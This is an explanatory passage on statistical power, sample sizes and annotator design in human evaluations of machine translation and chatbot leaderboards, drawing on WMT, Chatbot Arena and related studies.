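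In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons between translation systems from two years of Microsoft's internal campaigns, with about 600 Direct Assessment judgments per system. For each language pair, they looked for the score difference above which 95% of comparisons were significant. This threshold was typically 2 to 3 points, though it ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 in the ten most frequent language pairs. In nine of those ten, the median observed difference was smaller than the threshold. For English to German, the threshold was 3.5 points and the median difference was 0.7.

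Wei and colleagues then simulated how many judgments would be necessary. For English to French, detecting a 2-point gap would take 856 judgments across both systems, a 1-point gap 3,434 and a half-point gap 12,498. The number roughly quadruples each time the gap halves, as the formula predicts, although Wei and colleagues call the growth exponential. The simulation was optimistic. It predicted that 1,200 judgments should reveal an English-to-French gap of about 1.7 points, but the real comparisons became reliably significant only above 3.8.

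To make half of the past comparisons reliably significant, Microsoft would have needed at least twice as many judgments. Using automatic metrics to reduce the variance would usually have had the same effect as collecting only about 1.2 times as many.

### Stopping early

Wei and colleagues found a way to spend the same budget better. A 10-point gap may be obvious after a few hundred judgments, which would make collecting all 1,200 wasteful. But organisers can't simply test after every batch and stop at the first p-value below 5%, because each extra test is another chance for a false positive.

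*Interim testing* solves this with a few planned tests and a stricter threshold. With three tests, the organisers stop if the p-value is below 2.21%, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Wei and colleagues added a rule that the organisers also stop, and declare no winner, if the p-value is above 50% at any test. Stopping early saves judgments on the easiest and most hopeless comparisons, and the organisers can spend them on the ones in between.

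When Wei and colleagues simulated this procedure by resampling the Microsoft judgments, it needed an average of 990 judgments per comparison to match the power of a fixed sample of 1,200, a saving of 18%. At three times the original budget, the saving was about 27%. The savings came mostly from comparisons with moderate and large gaps. Very small gaps became less likely to reach significance because the rule for giving up often ended those comparisons early.

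### Power analyses from 2026

Lee applied the formula for votes to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Most were easy to separate. The stronger model's median win rate was 82%, a margin of 32 percentage points over even. In six pairs, however, the margin was within 10 points, with a median of 7.2. Detecting a 7.2-point margin with 90% power requires 506 decisive votes. Close comparisons were more common in a coding arena where voters could run the programs, with 27 of 66 pairs within 10 points of even. Some of those pairs had as few as ten decisive votes, so their margins are rough estimates.

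Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin before a full study. In one example, a system wins 56% of 50 votes, and the formula gives a sample size of 731 votes. But a win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70%, 66 votes would be enough, while at 50% there would be no gap to find. A pilot this small can identify a very large gap, but it can't determine how many votes a small gap requires. It is safer to calculate the sample size from the smallest gap that would affect a decision.

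The same problem affects benchmarks with answer keys, which need no annotators. Kotawala compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro with the next one down. The test has 12,032 questions, far more than most human evaluations use, but in four of the nine comparisons it had too few to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The number rose to six after Kotawala allowed for questions in the same subject being related.

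Other studies instead estimate how much data is needed for a stable ranking of the systems. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares speech synthesis systems for Indian languages, reports that rankings from 100 to 200 raters closely matched the ranking from the full data. The systems' scores were still uncertain at that point, and the paper advises caution about small differences between systems ranked next to each other. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) defines power as the probability of recovering the ranking. Based on a simulation of 24 systems, it set a minimum of 80 participants with 30 comparisons each, and the final study had 106 participants. A ranking can score well on such measures even if its top two systems are in the wrong order, so these sample sizes don't apply to detecting a particular small difference.

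### Whether undetectable gaps matter

If two systems are so close that thousands of judgments can't separate them, users may not care which one they get. Wei and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that organisers should accept that some small differences aren't worth detecting, and that an ideal evaluation would miss only differences that don't matter in practice.

Wei and Jia argue that researchers who can't detect small gaps can't tell which text-generation techniques work, because many techniques bring only small improvements. They grant that knowing about a small gap isn't always useful. Suppose a team makes five changes to a system, each worth 1 point, and tests each on 400 paragraphs. The chance of detecting any given change is 17%, and the chance of detecting none of them is 39%. The final system is 5 points better than the original, a gap that a test on about 126 paragraphs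 would reliably detect. Testing only the final system would take fewer paragraphs, but it wouldn't show which changes had helped or whether one of them had done harm.

The objection has more force when someone only has to choose between two finished systems. With 400 paragraphs and a true gap of 1 point, the better system will have the higher average 84% of the time, even though the difference is rarely significant. A buyer who picks the worse system by mistake loses only 1 point on average. That gap may still matter if it comes from rare failures. A system that scores 50 points lower on one paragraph in fifty, and the same on all the others, is 1 point worse on average, but its users may well notice.

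The smallest gap an evaluation can detect also depends on its budget, which is unrelated to how much the gap matters. To show that a gap is negligible, organisers must decide in advance how large a negligible gap can be, then collect enough judgments for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. If the limit is 1 point either way and the two systems are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 4,200 paragraphs at a standard deviation of 20 points, a third more than the 3,140 needed to detect a 1-point gap.

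## From pairs of systems to a full ranking

The sample-size formula covers one pair of systems. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, but organisers don't need 190 separate evaluations. If annotators score all twenty systems on the same items, each system's scores can be used in nineteen comparisons. The evaluation then takes ten times as many judgments as comparing one pair on the same number of items. The number of items needed depends on the smallest difference between neighbouring systems in the ranking.

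Suppose each of the twenty systems is exactly 1 point better than the next, and the score differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 785 items, enough to detect a 2-point gap with 80% power, the evaluation would find a significant difference in an average of 173 of the 190 pairs, or 91%, because most pairs are many points apart. But the chance of separating any two neighbours is only 29%. Raising that chance to 80% takes 3,140 items and increases the share of all pairs separated only to 98%. Even then, about four of the nineteen neighbouring pairs would typically not be separated. Organisers who care mainly about the top of the ranking can judge the weaker systems less often, as WMT planned to do in 2026.

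*Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012) was an early attempt to work out how many judgments a full ranking needs. WMT annotators at the time ranked five translations of a sentence at once, which produced ten pairwise judgments. Koehn gave each simulated system an average quality and let its individual translations vary around that average. He set the amount of variation so that the simulation separated about as many pairs of systems as the real 2012 campaign. The table shows his estimates for a typical amount of variation.

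| Share of pairs significantly different | 6 systems | 10 systems | 15 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 judgments | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 70% | 5,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 90% | 45,000 | 150,000 | 350,000 |

Separating 90% of the pairs among fifteen systems takes more than four times as many judgments as separating 80%. WMT collected 10,000 to 20,000 judgments per language pair in 2012, and Koehn recommended two to three times as many. Koehn writes that 13,000 judgments separate about 70% of the pairs among fifteen systems, but his table implies about 50%.

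### False positives among many pairs

More pairs also mean more chances of a false positive. Suppose all twenty systems are equally good. At the 5% threshold, 190 tests produce 9.5 false positives on average. These tend to occur together, because a system with a lucky score will seem to beat several others, but the chance of at least one is still about 92%. The first-place system leads the last-place system by an average of 2.6 standard errors, above the 1.96 needed for significance.

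The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.026% for 190 pairs. A lead must then exceed 3.65 standard errors, and detecting a given gap with 80% power takes about 2.6 times as many items, or about 8,070 for a 1-point gap in the example above. Evaluators can keep the ordinary threshold if they decided before the evaluation to compare only two particular systems, but not if they search the finished ranking for interesting gaps.

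The ranking rule that Kocmi and colleagues describe for WMT 2025 applies the 5% threshold to every pair without a correction. Koehn's simulation suggests this may do little harm when the systems really differ. He also used no correction, and a system's true rank fell outside its published range less than 1% of the time, though he calculated those ranges differently from WMT 2025.

### What WMT's rank ranges and clusters mean

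Koehn's rule counts all of a system's comparisons. If a system is significantly worse than two others and indistinguishable from three, its rank range is 3–6. WMT's 2025 rule starts from the system's own place and moves up and down the ranking until it reaches a significantly different system in each direction, so a single test can cut the range short.

This happened to the human translation in Czech-to-Ukrainian. It was significantly better than Claude 4, in seventh place, but not than DeepSeek-V3, in eighth, so its range was 4–6. Under Koehn's rule, DeepSeek-V3 would have counted, and the range would have been at least one place wider.

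Cluster boundaries fall where no system's range crosses from one side to the other. The system just above a boundary is always significantly better than the one just below it, but the difference can be tiny. In English-to-Chinese, Algharb was alone in the top cluster with an average of 88.4, only 0.2 points above Shy-hunyuan-MT, the best of the seventeen systems in the next cluster.

Algharb was significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT on these texts, with these annotators, but this doesn't show that the difference is large or that a repeat of the evaluation would find it again. Sharing the second cluster also doesn't mean that its seventeen systems are equally good, since their averages span 12.5 points.

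The number of clusters also depends heavily on how the rank ranges are calculated. Koehn tried a second method, called *bootstrap resampling*. A program draws a new set of judgments at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and ranks the systems again. After 1,000 rounds, it discards each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, and the rest form the range. With fifteen systems and 40,000 judgments, this produced an average of 4.7 clusters, compared with 1.7 from significance tests on the same kind of data. The true rank fell outside the range more often than with significance tests, but only 2% of the time.

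### Ranks from confidence intervals

Arena-style leaderboards attach a confidence interval to each rating instead of testing every pair. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* used this method to rank seven speech synthesis systems in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 listeners made over 120,000 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to 500 resampled sets of votes and took the middle 95% of each system's ratings as its interval. One system ranked above another only if its whole interval lay above the other's.

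Requiring that two ratings' intervals not overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If the ratings have independent errors of equal size, the gap between them is significant at 2.77 times the standard error of either rating, but their intervals stop overlapping only at 3.92 times. Two systems can therefore share a rank even though a direct test would find a significant difference between them.

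In the speech study, Eleven Labs v3 (1,056.3 ± 2) and Sonic 3 (1,050.8 ± 3) shared second place, and the paper describes them as statistically indistinguishable. Their printed intervals, which use rounded margins, do not quite overlap. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between 2.5 and 3 standard errors, depending on the rounding, and would be significant in an ordinary test. But the gap is tiny, corresponding to a predicted win rate of 50.8%. A better way to compare two systems is to record the gap between their scores in every resampled fit and calculate an interval from those gaps.

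These intervals cover only the noise from sampling votes, not the choice of test sentences, which can matter more. Eleven Labs v3 led Sonic 3 by about 10 points on sentences with numbers and abbreviations written out as words, but Sonic 3 led by 5 points on sentences that kept digits and symbols. Which system ranks higher overall therefore depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contains.

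Uncertainty can also improve a system's rank. Suppose eight systems have ratings between 1,315 and 1,330, each with an interval of ±5, and a ninth has a rating of 1,300. If the ninth also has an interval of ±5, the other eight intervals all lie wholly above its own, and it ranks ninth. If it has fewer votes and an interval of ±40, none of them do, and it shares first place. Reporting a range of possible ranks instead of a single rank makes this uncertainty visible.

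### How a Bradley–Terry fit pools votes

A leaderboard that only counted wins would favour systems that met weak opponents. Suppose system X wins 55% of its votes against a weak opponent, while system Y wins 45% against a strong opponent rated 100 points higher than the weak one. X is therefore rated 35 points above the weak opponent. Y is 35 points below the strong opponent, which puts it 65 points above the weak one. Y's rating is 30 points higher than X's, even though Y won a smaller share of its votes.

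The calculation works because the model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B has the same odds against C, then A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of 69%. With many systems, the votes never follow this rule exactly, so the fitting program adjusts the ratings until each system's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number of wins.

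An indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one. If A and C have each been compared only with B, estimating the gap between A and C takes four times as many total votes as a direct comparison of the same precision, because the errors in both results add up and each result gets only half the votes. But in a full ranking, every vote helps to estimate many gaps. If twenty nearly equal systems are all compared equally often, fitting all the votes together estimates each gap as precisely as ten times as many direct votes on that pair would alone.

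Pooling greatly reduces the number of votes a ranking needs. Giving each of the 190 pairs the 9,480 decisive votes that a 10-point rating gap requires would take 1.8 million votes. With pooling, about 180,000 votes give every pair the same precision, which is nineteen times as many as one comparison needs.

Bakshi and colleagues checked how well the multiplication rule holds on Chatbot Arena. For each pair of models, they compared the result of direct votes with the result implied by votes against shared opponents, using the scale where ratings add. Among unrelated models, the two nearly matched on average, with the direct result 0.99 times the implied one. Between versions of the same model, the direct result was 1.28 times the implied one.

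### When pooled votes mislead

The rule fails for related models, which matters to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. For example, yi-large-preview had a predicted win rate of 55% against yi-large but won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

Bakshi and colleagues used simulations to test how a developer should allocate votes on such a question. In each of 66 pairs of related models, they treated the later model as the new version. The new version received a fixed number of decisive votes, either all from comparisons with the old version or spread across comparisons with unrelated models. The table shows the typical error in its estimated win rate against the old version, in percentage points.

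| Decisive votes | Direct votes | Votes spread over other opponents | Spread votes, corrected for relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With 1,000 votes, the error was 1.5 points for direct votes and 3.0 points for votes spread over other opponents. More votes reduce random error, but the estimate from spread votes keeps a bias of about 2.5 points because the ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts the predicted win rate too close to 50%.

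The simulation follows from the model that Bakshi and colleagues had already fitted to the Arena votes, so it isn't independent evidence for that model. It also assumes they know exactly how much more decisive votes are when the two models are related. If the true effect is weaker, the bias is smaller. The direct votes don't depend on this assumption, and their errors are close to what random sampling alone would produce.

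The bias affects the size of a new version's lead more than its place on the leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2024 ratings for relatedness, the ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and none changed by more than 8. No two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the correction had little effect on the ranking as a whole.

Pooling would fail more seriously if preferences ran in a circle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 60% of the time, the fit would give all three the same rating and predict 50% for every pair. This doesn't seem to be a big problem on Chatbot Arena, where Bakshi and colleagues found that adding parameters for such circles hardly improved predictions of unseen votes.

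### How soon the order becomes stable

The order of the systems usually becomes stable before their scores do. Two systems are ranked correctly whenever the better one scores higher, which happens 95% of the time if the true gap is 1.64 standard errors. To find the same gap significant with 80% power, it must equal 2.80 standard errors, which takes nearly three times as many items. In Koehn's simulation with fifteen systems, 10,000 judgments were enough to order about 87% of pairs correctly, but about 12,000 were needed to find even half of the pairs significantly different.

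The speech study measured how well smaller groups of raters reproduced the full ranking and how wide the confidence intervals were. The ranking of seven systems needed about 100 raters to reach the target rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The ranking of five systems needed about 200. With those numbers of raters, the confidence intervals were still 21 rating points wide on average for the seven systems and 17 for the five.

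Five systems needed more raters than seven, which may be partly due to the measure used. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven lowers the correlation to 0.96, which still meets the target, but the same swap in a ranking of five lowers it to 0.90.

Most of the systems were also quite far apart. Five of the six gaps between neighbours in the full ranking were between 28 and 137 points, and only the gap between Eleven Labs v3 and Sonic 3 was small. With 100 raters, the intervals were about four times as wide as that gap. Getting a stable order for seven nearly equal systems would take far more raters.

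With 200 raters, the study also needed about 1,000 different sentences for a stable ranking of five or seven systems, and about 500 for three. Beyond that, extra sentences mainly made the scores more precise.

### Ties and claims of human parity

Many comparisons between strong systems find no significant difference. Readers can interpret such a tie only if they know how large a gap the evaluation could have missed. Wei and colleagues suggest reading a non-significant result as a sign that the true gap is probably below the minimum detectable effect. In Microsoft's English-to-French evaluations, that minimum was 3.8 points and the median observed gap was only 1.2, so a tie ruled out little beyond unusually large gaps.

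A tie is especially tempting to mistake for equality when one of the systems is a human translator. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their Chinese-to-English news translation had reached *human parity*, meaning its quality was indistinguishable from that of human translation. Graham, Haddow and Koehn re-examined the claim in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020) and warned that such findings can be false negatives from tests with too little power.

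*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, the 2019 preprint of that study, reports that Microsoft collected about 1,630 usable judgments per system, but on only 181 different sentences, each judged about nine times. People had translated almost half of these sentences from English into Chinese, and the systems then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit, which can make it easier for a machine to translate. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Combo-6 is the Microsoft system that scored highest overall.

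| Translation | 92 sentences written in Chinese | 89 sentences translated into Chinese | All 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| WMT's human translation | 61.1 | 63.0 | 62.0 |

The machine led only on sentences originally written in English. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) had already reported that the human translation was significantly better on text originally written in Chinese, both in its own evaluation and in Microsoft's data. The result also depended on which human translation the machine was compared with. Combo-6 scored above WMT's human translation on both kinds of text, but below Microsoft's human translation on the Chinese originals.

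Graham and colleagues then calculated how many sentences a fair test would need. On the Chinese originals, the human translation had beaten its closest machine competitor in 56.5% of sentences. For a gap of about that size, 110 translations gave only about 34% power, and 385 gave just over 80%. Their estimate is rough because the win rate came from only 92 sentences.

They repeated the evaluation with around 900 translations per system, all of text originally written in Chinese. Crowd workers scored each sentence within its document. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also scored whole documents, about 110 per system. The human translation again scored higher, 78.9 to 76.0, but this difference was not significant, so someone who saw only the document scores could have declared parity.

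The larger evaluation also produced a tie. Machine translations that people had corrected averaged 76.6, almost the same as Combo-6. This result makes a moderate gap unlikely, but it doesn't show that the systems are equal. Graham and colleagues call the tie legitimate because the sample was large enough. But according to their own power table, a test with 880 translations had an 83% chance of finding a difference if the better system won 54% of the time, and only a 31% chance if it won 52%.

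In WMT's 2025 English-to-Korean evaluation, the top cluster contained Shy-hunyuan-MT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation. The human translation lost an average of 1.9 MQM points per segment and Gemini lost 2.7. That difference is nearly one minor error per segment, so their being in the same cluster is poor evidence that Gemini translates as well as the human.

### Testing for equivalence

Unlike an ordinary test, an *equivalence test* assumes that the systems differ by at least some margin, and the data have to show that they don't. The organisers have to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could always pick one wide enough for the test to succeed.

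An evaluation can show a significant difference, equivalence, both or neither, depending on where the confidence interval for the gap lies. The intervals below are invented, and the equivalence margin is 1 point either way.

| Interval for A's lead | Significant difference? | Within the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 3.0 | Yes | No | A is better by more than 1 point |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes | A is better, but by less than 1 point |
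| −0.6 to 0.7 | No | Yes | Any gap is smaller than 1 point |
| −0.5 to 3.5 | No | No | The evaluation can't settle the question |

The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, each at 5% significance. One checks that A's lead is less than the margin, and the other checks that B's lead is. Passing both is equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the difference fitting within the margin. If the two systems are truly equal and the standard deviation is 20 points, an 80% chance of passing both tests requires about 3,430 paragraphs, compared with 4,200 if a 95% interval must fit.

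Small real differences make equivalence much harder to show. If A is truly half a point better, the required number rises to about 9,900 paragraphs, because the interval must fit within the half-point left on one side. Human parity can be easier to test if the claim is only that the machine is not worse than the human by more than the margin. This is a *non-inferiority test*, which requires only one of the two tests used for equivalence and about 2,470 paragraphs if the machine and the human are truly equal.

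If annotators miss most errors and give every translation about 95, the interval for the difference in scores will be narrow and close to zero, and even a poor system will pass as equivalent, however large the sample. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) therefore examines who the raters are, how much of the surrounding text they see and how good the human translation is. Organisers can also include outputs with known flaws, as WMT did with its damaged copies in 2024, and accept a finding of equivalence only if the annotators score those outputs clearly lower.

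Two systems that are each equivalent to a third may not be equivalent to each other. If A is within 1 point of B, and B is within 1 point of C, A and C could be almost 2 points apart. To show that all the systems in a cluster are equivalent, organisers have to test every pair, including the highest-scoring system against the lowest.

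## Dividing the work among items and annotators

The sample-size formula uses a single number, σ, for all the variation in score differences, but that variation has several sources. Adding items reduces one part of it and adding annotators reduces another, so organisers who know the size of each part can get more precision from the same number of judgments.

### Three sources of variance

Suppose an evaluation has n items, a annotators who share the work equally, and k judgments of each output. The variance of a system's average, which is the square of its standard error, is then roughly:

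variance of the average = V_items / n + V_annotators / a + V_noise / (n × k)

V_items is the variation in the system's true quality from one item to the next. V_annotators is the variation in how strict the annotators are. V_noise is the remaining variation, from causes such as lapses of attention or one annotator's dislike of a particular phrase.

The same formula works for comparing two systems if every term describes A's lead over B instead of A's score. When the same annotators score both systems, a strict annotator lowers both scores and the lead doesn't change. V_annotators then covers only differences in preference, such as when some annotators favour A's formal style and others don't.

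### A second judgment or a new item

When the total number of judgments is fixed, judging an output a second time means evaluating one fewer new item. If each output gets k judgments, the variance from items and noise is (k × V_items + V_noise) divided by the total number of judgments, so it is always lowest with one judgment per output.

In Wei and Jia's 2019 WMT figures, single judgments had a variance of about 829, of which 372 came from real differences in quality between outputs and 457 from annotators. In the table, all the annotator variance counts as noise.

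| Items | Judgments per output | Total judgments | Standard error of a system's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.18 points |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | 1.41 points |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 1.62 points |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 2.12 points |

If the organisers can afford 1,200 judgments instead of 600, using the extra 600 on new items halves the variance, while using them for second judgments of the same outputs reduces it by only 28%.

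For a fixed number of judgments, collecting two per output instead of one halves the number of items and raises the variance of the estimate by the items' share of the total variance, which is 45% in the 2019 data. Each further judgment per output adds the same amount again. Microsoft's 2018 parity test used 1,630 judgments per system, about nine per sentence. With the 2019 variances, these would be only as precise as about 355 judgments of different sentences.

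The share varies between datasets. Wei and colleagues report 23% for crowd workers' scores of translations into English in 2021. The share is smaller for a gap between two systems than for one system's average, because good systems tend to score low on the same items. In the 2019 data, double judging would raise the variance of the gap by 29% if the two systems' true scores had a correlation of 0.5, but by only 8% if the correlation were 0.9. Second judgments therefore reduce precision only slightly when two systems are nearly identical, but new items are still at least as good.

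WMT's 2025 Czech-to-Ukrainian evaluation collected two judgments per output on about half of its 452 segments. The same number of judgments could have covered nearly every segment once. However, the organisers had picked the segments on which the systems differed most, so judging the rest would probably have revealed less.

Several judgments per output make more sense when new items are scarce or expensive. If a new item costs c times as much to prepare as one judgment, the best number of judgments per output is:

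k = √(c × V_noise / V_items)

With the 2019 variances and an item that costs as much as nine judgments, k is 3.3, so about three judgments per output are best. If twenty systems share the item, its cost per system falls to less than half that of a judgment, and one judgment per output is best again. Organisers also need some repeated judgments to measure agreement and find careless annotators, but a small shared batch is enough.

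### Too few annotators

New items can't reduce the V_annotators term. If only three people judge, their preferences affect the result however many items they see.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own data. Eight language models summarised Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated all eight summaries of 290 sentences from 1 to 5. A conventional test over sentences found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three annotators as a sample of possible annotators, none of the 28 differences was significant.

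The three annotators disagreed about which systems were better. Removing one of them changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair and last with another. Length was part of the reason, as one annotator showed no significant preference for longer answers. Another gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji.

The study's published variances suggest that adding more sentences would have helped little. Differences in annotators' preferences alone give the estimated gap between two systems a standard error of about 0.21 points. The remaining noise, averaged over 870 judgments per system, adds only about 0.04. The best and worst systems were 0.34 points apart.

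Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking, in which at least 80% of the variance in the systems' averages reflects real differences, would require 27 annotators. Even 27 may be too few, because the data give no evidence of real differences. The eight averages were closer together than annotator disagreement alone would typically make them if all the systems were equal.

An evaluation can use more annotators without collecting more judgments per output. If 27 people had each rated all eight systems on about 11 of the 290 sentences, the evaluation would have needed a third as many judgments, and by the formula, the standard error from preferences and noise would have fallen from about 0.22 to 0.10. Emoji summaries are unusually subjective to judge, though, and trained translators agree more about which systems are good.

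### Judging every system on the same items

Suppose system A scores 95 on an easy paragraph and 65 on a hard one, and system B scores 92 and 62. A leads by 3 points on each paragraph. But if A translates only the easy paragraph and B only the hard one, A appears to lead by 33 points. A paired design avoids this error because both systems translate the same paragraphs.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measures how much pairing helps in six WMT datasets. For each pair of systems, it compares the variance of the gap between their scores under a paired design with what the variance would be if each system had been judged on different items. The table's last column is a rough conversion that assumes both systems' scores have equal variance.

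| Dataset | Protocol | Average rise in variance without pairing | Correlation that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian, 2022 | MQM | 181% | 0.64 |
| English to German, 2022 | MQM | 128% | 0.56 |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | MQM | 128% | 0.56 |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | ESA | 56% | 0.36 |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | Based on DA | 18% | 0.15 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | Based on DA | 16% | 0.14 |

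A 181% rise in variance means an unpaired evaluation needs 2.8 times as many judgments as a paired one for the same precision. Pairing reduced the variance for every pair of systems in five of the six datasets and for 98% of pairs in the other.

The benefit of pairing comes from the covariance term in the earlier formula for the variance of a difference. If the two systems' scores were uncorrelated, pairing would not make the comparison more precise, and if one system did well on the items where the other did badly, pairing would make it less precise.

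The correlation is weaker when scores are noisy and stronger when the same annotator judges both systems. Either effect could explain why the MQM datasets benefited most. But the languages, years and annotators also differed, so the table doesn't show that MQM was the cause.

### How repeatable a ranking is

Pairing means that the systems are judged on the same items, but organisers still have to decide which annotators judge which outputs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested these choices by simulating many evaluations from one large set of MQM annotations.

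Riley and colleagues used 181 documents from WMT 2022. Fifteen English-to-German and thirteen English-to-Chinese systems had translated them, counting one human translation in each language as a system. Three professional translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese annotated each output, producing nearly 140,000 segment ratings. Riley and colleagues then simulated studies by drawing some of these ratings according to a particular design, such as one annotator per document. They repeated the draw, usually 250 times per design, and checked whether the studies agreed.

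Their measure, *stable ranking probability*, is the share of comparisons between two studies of the same design in which the second study preserves the direction of every significant difference found in the first. For example, if the first finds that A is significantly better than B and C is significantly better than D, the second must also place A above B and C above D, though its differences needn't be significant.

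Riley and colleagues chose this strict measure because rank correlations depend mostly on pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. One weakness is that a study automatically succeeds if it finds no significant differences. But they also tried about a dozen other measures, and all led to the same recommendations.

**Grouping items.** Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same annotator had the largest effect. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs at random. In an intermediate design, each annotator judged the same number of outputs from each system, but not necessarily from the same documents. This helped considerably but was generally less stable than full grouping.

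Differences in how strictly annotators score explain much of the benefit. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English data of Freitag and colleagues, the strictest of six professionals gave an average penalty of 6.27 MQM points per segment, and the most lenient gave 3.50. The averages for the eight machine translation systems ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. The annotators scored different documents, which may account for part of the gap between them, but a system assigned to the most lenient annotator more often by chance could easily have moved up several places.

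Grouping also cancels an annotator's reactions to a particular text. Scores depend partly on who gives them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes an ESA campaign in which two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 points when one annotator scored a translation twice.

Riley and colleagues recommend giving every annotator an equal share of the work. This gave more stable results for German, but for Chinese, results were more stable when a few annotators did most of the work.

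They attribute this to how the annotators in each group disagreed. Pairs of Chinese annotators ranked the systems very similarly over all the documents they shared, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.85, but the correlation on single documents was only 0.29. For German annotators, the figures were 0.69 and 0.40. When one Chinese annotator judged a large block of documents, the disagreements on single documents averaged out, so the choice of annotator hardly mattered. When several annotators split the block, each judged too few documents for the disagreements to average out.

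This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it separately. A stable ranking can also be inaccurate, since a single annotator who judged everything might produce the same ranking each time and still have unusual preferences. This is a reason to share the work equally among annotators even where the simulations favour concentrating it.

**Ratings per item.** In both languages, rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each. This agrees with the variance formula. For this test, Riley and colleagues drew new documents for each simulated study. In their other experiments, they compared only studies that used the same documents, so those results measure the effect of annotator assignment on the ranking, but not the effect of document choice.

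**Normalising scores.** Organisers often correct for severity by converting scores to *z-scores*. They subtract each annotator's average from that annotator's scores and divide by the standard deviation. Z-scores gave the most stable rankings of the four options tested, which included unadjusted scores. The improvement was mostly modest when each annotator had judged all systems on the same documents and the work was evenly shared. It was much larger when either condition was missing. For Chinese, normalising could make ungrouped studies as stable as grouped ones.

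Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly. Z-scores are useful mainly when the study design is already flawed. They also rely on annotators having received comparable work. If one annotator judged mostly weak systems, subtracting that annotator's average would hide how weak those systems were.

Riley and colleagues don't recommend a specific number of items, because the right balance between cost and reliability depends on the study's purpose. They report stability for studies ranging from about 20 documents to all 181.

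The study covers two language pairs and one protocol, and its annotators were experienced professionals. The best number of ratings per item could be different for crowd workers, who may be less consistent.

### More ratings per item in later studies

Later translation studies have kept the grouped design. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), the same three annotators judge every system's translation of a document. Collecting more ratings per item has helped less. Popov and colleagues collected three ESA annotations of each output instead of one. The averaged scores varied less but separated the systems into the same number of clusters, at three times the cost.

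In studies of safety and toxicity ratings, by contrast, collecting more ratings per item has often helped more than adding new items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies from 2026 in which this was often the case. One of them recommends more than ten ratings per item.

The disagreement arises largely because the studies measure different things. A translation campaign is meant to estimate each system's average score. In the safety studies, people's ratings are the standard, and a model does well if its own ratings match them. If 40% of people find a reply offensive, a single rating can't show that, so a model that correctly predicts the 40% gets credit only if many people have rated the reply.

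Pandita and colleagues simulated two models by resampling human ratings and randomly changing some of the second model's. One dataset contained 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. When they compared the models by the average difference between each model's distribution of ratings and people's, 1,000 ratings were enough for a significant result, and the best design had 100 people rate ten conversations. When they used the most common rating of each conversation instead, they needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation. For toxic comments, the same measure worked best with one rating per comment.

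Their main contribution is tracking who gave each rating. In the toxicity data, the same people rated batches of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored this grouping, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in the most common rating, but it took 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch and its annotators together. The simulation tried only a few totals, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the increase may be smaller than fivefold. But treating one person's ratings as independent clearly makes an evaluation look more precise than it is.

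### Unstable rankings from the choice of texts

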